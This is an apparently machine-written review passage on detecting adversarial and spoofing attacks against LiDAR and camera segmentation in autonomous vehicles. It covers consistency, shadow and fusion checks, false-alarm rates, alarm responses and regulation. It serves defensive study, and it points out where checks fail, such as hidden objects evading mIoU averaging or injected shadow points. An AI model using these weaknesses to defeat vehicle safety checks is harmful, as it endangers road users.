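Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, use the fact that a pixel's label depends on its surroundings. Their check works as follows:

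1. It picks two overlapping square crops of an image, each 512 pixels wide and shifted against each other by 32 to 64 pixels.
2. The network segments each crop separately.
3. The check computes the mIoU between the two sets of labels where the crops overlap.
4. It repeats this for K pairs of crops and averages the results.
5. It raises an alarm if the average is below the lowest value found on a set of clean images.

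Clean objects mostly keep their labels when the crop shifts, but a perturbation computed for the whole image loses some of its effect, so the labels from the two crops differ.

The test used street photographs and two attacks that replaced all the labels in an image, for example with the outline of a cartoon cat. Xiao and colleagues measured the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the check ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. For one of the attacks, the AUC was 92% to 97% with one pair of crops and 100% with five or more. It stayed near 100% when the attacker also optimised the perturbation for K random crops. A simpler check, which blurs the image and compares the labels before and after, fell to an AUC of 0% in some adaptive tests, meaning it ranked every attacked image as less suspicious than every clean one.

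Xiao and colleagues attribute this resistance to the large number of possible crops. They add that attacking more crops takes far more computation, but an attacker who prepares a sample in advance has time for that.

The check is probably much weaker against object hiding, because its mIoU averages only over classes that appear in both crops. Suppose both crops label the same 80,000 pixels as road, but one labels a pedestrian of 1,000 pixels correctly and the other labels the pedestrian as road too. The person class then drops out of the average, and the IoU for road is still 80,000/81,000, or 98.8%. Comparing labels object by object would avoid this.

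No published test appears to apply the check to point clouds, but it would be easy to adapt. Many indoor networks already process a room in blocks, so the software could shift the blocks and compare the labels. This might expose the cardboard attack on PointNet when the shifted block contains the parked car but not the cardboard, because the attack works through the maximum that PointNet takes over a block. RandLA-Net would need a looser threshold, because its random sampling can change labels even on a clean scan.

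### Successive scans

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) detects attacks on video by checking whether a network's outputs are consistent over time, since a car that was there a tenth of a second ago should still be there now. It estimates how each pixel moves between frames, uses that motion to build a substitute for the current frame from earlier ones, and compares the network's outputs for the real and substitute frames. It detected more than 95% of attacked frames in tasks that included semantic segmentation, and an adaptive attack using EOT hardly changed the rate. It takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds per frame, so only the faster settings fit into the 0.1 seconds between LiDAR scans.

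Labels also change between frames without an attack. *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss* notes that segmentation networks are often unstable on ordinary video and proposes a training loss that penalises the instability. Training with it could lower the false-alarm rate of a temporal check.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a check for LiDAR. A motion network uses 20 earlier scans to predict which class should occupy each cell of an overhead map. 3D-TC2 raises an alarm if the most common predicted class inside an object detector's box differs from the class the detector gave that box. A ghost car that appears in a single scan is absent from the earlier ones, so the network should predict background in its cells.

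3D-TC2 caught 98% of ghost cars but 47% to 57% of ghost pedestrians, depending on the detector. It caught 95% of ghost cyclists with one detector and 46% with the other. But the check would also flag most of the real cyclists that the detector found, because on clean scans the motion network predicted a cyclist in fewer than 10% of the cells inside cyclist boxes.

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points themselves, without boxes:

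1. ADoPT estimates how the points in the last ten scans have moved and shifts them to where they should be now.
2. It merges them with the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters.
3. It removes every cluster that contains at least one older point.
4. If enough is left, made up only of new points, it raises an alarm.

ADoPT caught 95% to 98% of dense ghost objects (up to 200 points), with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. For sparse ghost cars (up to 64 points), it caught 85%, with false alarms on 9.3% of clean scans. Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering separately for the two attacks, but nobody would know in advance which attack a vehicle will face. The dense setting also ignores clusters of fewer than 17 points, which could include a distant pedestrian. ADoPT needs 2.1 seconds per scan, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 29 metres. It can run in 0.7 seconds with some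 loss of accuracy.

Neither LiDAR check would detect most attacks on segmentation. If an attacker moves each point by a few centimetres, the points stay in the same clusters and only their labels change. A check for segmentation would have to carry the labels forward from scan to scan and compare them. It could still miss an attack that works on every scan, because the wrong labels would be consistent. The check by You and colleagues would also miss an object hidden by something placed on the road before the vehicle arrives, as they acknowledge. Cardboard beside a parked car is such a case, and Zhu and colleagues kept their attack working over 30 scans.

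An object's motion can still reveal that its label is wrong. *That Person Moves Like A Car* presents PercepGuard, a system that checks whether a detected object's class matches its path, and reports a 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. In LiDAR segmentation, the same principle would flag a moving car labeled "vegetation", but not a parked car with the same wrong label.

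### Occlusion and free space

A solid object blocks the laser. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, built the CARLO check on this principle. For each detected vehicle, it takes all the points in the directions that the box covers and computes

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in those directions)

Suppose 200 laser beams point towards a box around a detected car. If the car is real, perhaps 10 pass through its windows and reach something behind it, so g, the share of beams that pass through the box, is 5%. If an attacker has injected 60 fake points, the other 140 beams pass through the empty space, and g is 70%. When g is inconclusive, CARLO uses a slower test that measures how much of the box is empty space. Together, the two tests take about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

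On the KITTI driving dataset, CARLO reduced the success rate of spoofing from more than 95% to about 5.5% on average. Sun and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that moved and rotated the fake points to make the detector draw a smaller box with less empty space in it. This attack failed, but an attacker who could rearrange individual points would have more options.

The result did not carry over to another dataset. When Cho and colleagues tested CARLO on nuScenes, which comes from a sparser 32-beam sensor, it flagged 48% to 54% of attacked scans and 47% to 48% of clean ones, hardly better than chance. They attribute this to boxes that fit the objects poorly.

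*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) instead checks the ground behind an object, where a real one leaves an empty region, or shadow. Points inside the shadow raise an anomaly score, especially those near the shadow's centre line or close to the object. The method detected 94% of ghost objects on KITTI but also flagged 6.9% of real ones, mostly because of points from larger objects behind them. These rates are for exact, hand-labelled boxes and would probably be worse with a detector's own boxes. An attacker could also inject points into a real car's shadow to make the car look fake. A second classifier recognised such attacks unless the attacker could inject about 200 points.

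Shadows can also reveal hidden objects. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search the scan for empty regions and trace each one back to the object that caused it, even if the detector missed that object. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) points out that sensor noise can also leave empty regions, and that an object may be hidden without leaving a shadow.

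This would be the most useful of the physical checks for segmentation. If the network labels a parked car as ground, the points labelled as ground rise more than a metre and cast a shadow, which real ground does not do. A check could flag this without any information about how the attack works. It would not help if the network labelled the car as vegetation, because a bush also casts a shadow.

Some attacks also remove the data a check needs. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes one that sends false echoes from very close to the sensor. The LiDAR discards returns below its minimum range, so the real obstacle's points disappear as well. Existing defences failed against this attack, so its designers proposed two new checks.

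### Cameras and radar

A camera offers a more independent comparison. Software can project each LiDAR point into the camera image, compare the point's label with the one an image network gives that pixel, and raise an alarm if the labels differ for many points on one object. A similar test for object detectors flags LiDAR objects that have no counterpart in the image. No published study appears to have measured how often comparing point labels this way detects attacks or raises false alarms.

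The test assumes that the sensors rarely disagree without an attack, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) argues that cameras often miss objects in low light or behind obstructions. Its attack exploits this uncertainty by using a mirror to make the LiDAR record an object that the camera does not see. If the vehicle ignores such disagreements, the ghost object remains, but if it reacts to all of them, it will raise a false alarm whenever the camera misses a real object.

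The camera and LiDAR can also agree when the LiDAR data has been altered. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who moves a pedestrian's LiDAR points directly away from the vehicle. The pedestrian then appears farther away but still covers the same part of the camera image, so a simple comparison of the two sensors doesn't detect the change. The paper proposes comparing the relationships between objects in the two views, and its case studies show that this reveals the change. Radar could help, since it measures distance independently.

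*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks for sensor spoofing without a second detector. It tracks distinctive points in the camera image and compares their positions with those expected from the vehicle's estimated movement. The paper reports that it caught every type of spoofing it was tested against within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Using several sensors protects a vehicle only if their errors are independent. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss an object 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. But an attacker can make the errors coincide by designing one object that deceives both sensors. One object is enough because its shape affects both the laser reflections and the camera image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) optimised the shape of an object so that a system combining the two sensors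 failed to detect it, then 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors.

An attacker can also use two coordinated signals to create a false object. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an infrared projection into the camera together with a matching cluster of LiDAR points. *SoK* (2026) reports a similar simulation in which a fusion network gave a non-existent pedestrian a confidence score of 0.74 and a real car in the same scene only 0.43. Both results come from simulations, without the hardware being built, so they show that the fusion network would accept such signals but not that an attacker could produce them on a road.

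Checking a coloured point cloud against a camera image is less reliable if the cloud's colours come from the same camera, because someone who tampers with the image changes both sides of the comparison.

### False alarms per hour

The next table summarises the checks with measured results. The rates come from different datasets and cannot be ranked directly.

| Check | Alarm when | Measured result | Tested on |
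|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping crops | Crops give different labels | AUC near 100% | Camera segmentation |
| AdvIT | Output differs from that for earlier frames | Over 95% detected | Video, including segmentation |
| 3D-TC2 | Predicted class differs from the box | 46–99% detected; 16–21% false alarms in the tests by Cho and colleagues | LiDAR object detection |
| ADoPT | New cluster has no history | 85–98% detected; 4.5–9.3% false alarms | Spoofed LiDAR objects |
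| CARLO | Too many beams pass through the box | About 95% detected on KITTI; 48–54% on nuScenes, with 47–48% false alarms | LiDAR object detection |
| Shadow-Catcher | Points lie in the object's shadow | 94% detected; 6.9% false alarms | LiDAR objects with hand-labelled boxes |
| PercepGuard | Path does not fit the class | 99% detected; 5% false alarms | Tracked objects |

A LiDAR that produces 10 scans per second produces 36,000 per hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per scan would cause 36 false alarms an hour, and the lower of ADoPT's rates, 4.5%, would cause 1,620. A check would need a rate of about 0.000003% to average one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving.

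Because attacks are rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one hour of driving in 1,000 includes an attack that lasts 30 scans, and the sensor makes 10 scans per second. A check with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 29 correct alarms and 36,000 false ones in those 1,000 hours. Sun and colleagues report a precision of at least 99.5% for CARLO, but precision depends on how many attacks the test contains, so this figure does not show what share of alarms would be correct in ordinary driving.

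Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would cut ADoPT's 1,620 per hour to about three, and a check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise one in roughly 28,000 hours. The improvement would be smaller in practice because whatever confuses a check, such as a shop window, usually stays in view for many scans. Waiting for two more scans also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 3 metres.

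### After an alarm

The simplest response is to remove whatever the check flags as fake. CARLO deletes suspicious vehicles from the detector's output, and Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the spoofed points. If the alarm is false, this is dangerous because the vehicle would ignore a real obstacle. You and colleagues recommend putting collision avoidance first, even if the check may be wrong. They also suggest using their check on recorded scans to investigate incidents.

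For segmentation, deletion makes little sense because the vehicle still needs labels for the points. A more cautious rule would keep the most dangerous plausible label. If the current scan labels a region as road but the previous scan or the camera labels it as a car, the vehicle would plan as though a car were there. It could then slow down, rely more on its other sensors, or pull over if the disagreement continues. An alarm could also switch on a purifier such as DU-AP, which Gkillas and colleagues ran on a car computer. Ordinary scans would then avoid any loss of accuracy from purification.

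If a vehicle brakes when a check flags suspicious input, an attacker can stop it by triggering the check, without deceiving the network. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. A gradual response limited to the suspicious region would make such attacks less useful.

### Standards and law

Two international standards deal with the safety of vehicle perception. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. The manufacturer must look for conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a shop window that confuses the LiDAR but not a mirror that someone placed to confuse it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a framework for AI in road vehicles. It treats robustness as a property that manufacturers may need to specify and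 test, but they must derive the target from their own system's safety requirements.

UN Regulation 155 deals with deliberate attacks and is binding in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a certified cybersecurity management system, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them, and test whether their measures work. Those risks can include adversarial attacks on perception, but the regulation does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score.

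Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that use adversarial samples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles, because Article 2(2) excludes products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, and those laws include the EU's type-approval regulations for motor vehicles. Articles 107 and 109 amend those regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components. The requirements of Article 15 can therefore apply to a car's segmentation network only through type-approval law. Whether Article 15 applies directly to other robots depends on which product law covers them.

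An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products, but neither date by itself makes Article 15 apply to cars.

None of these four texts sets a measurable level of adversarial robustness for perception, such as a minimum IoU for pedestrians under a stated attack. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but LiDAR segmentation has no accepted attack benchmark yet. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a benchmark for LiDAR spoofing in real driving sequences and includes detectors that use several scans or a camera, but it covers only object detection. For now, a manufacturer must choose its own attacks and pass mark and justify them to the approval authority.
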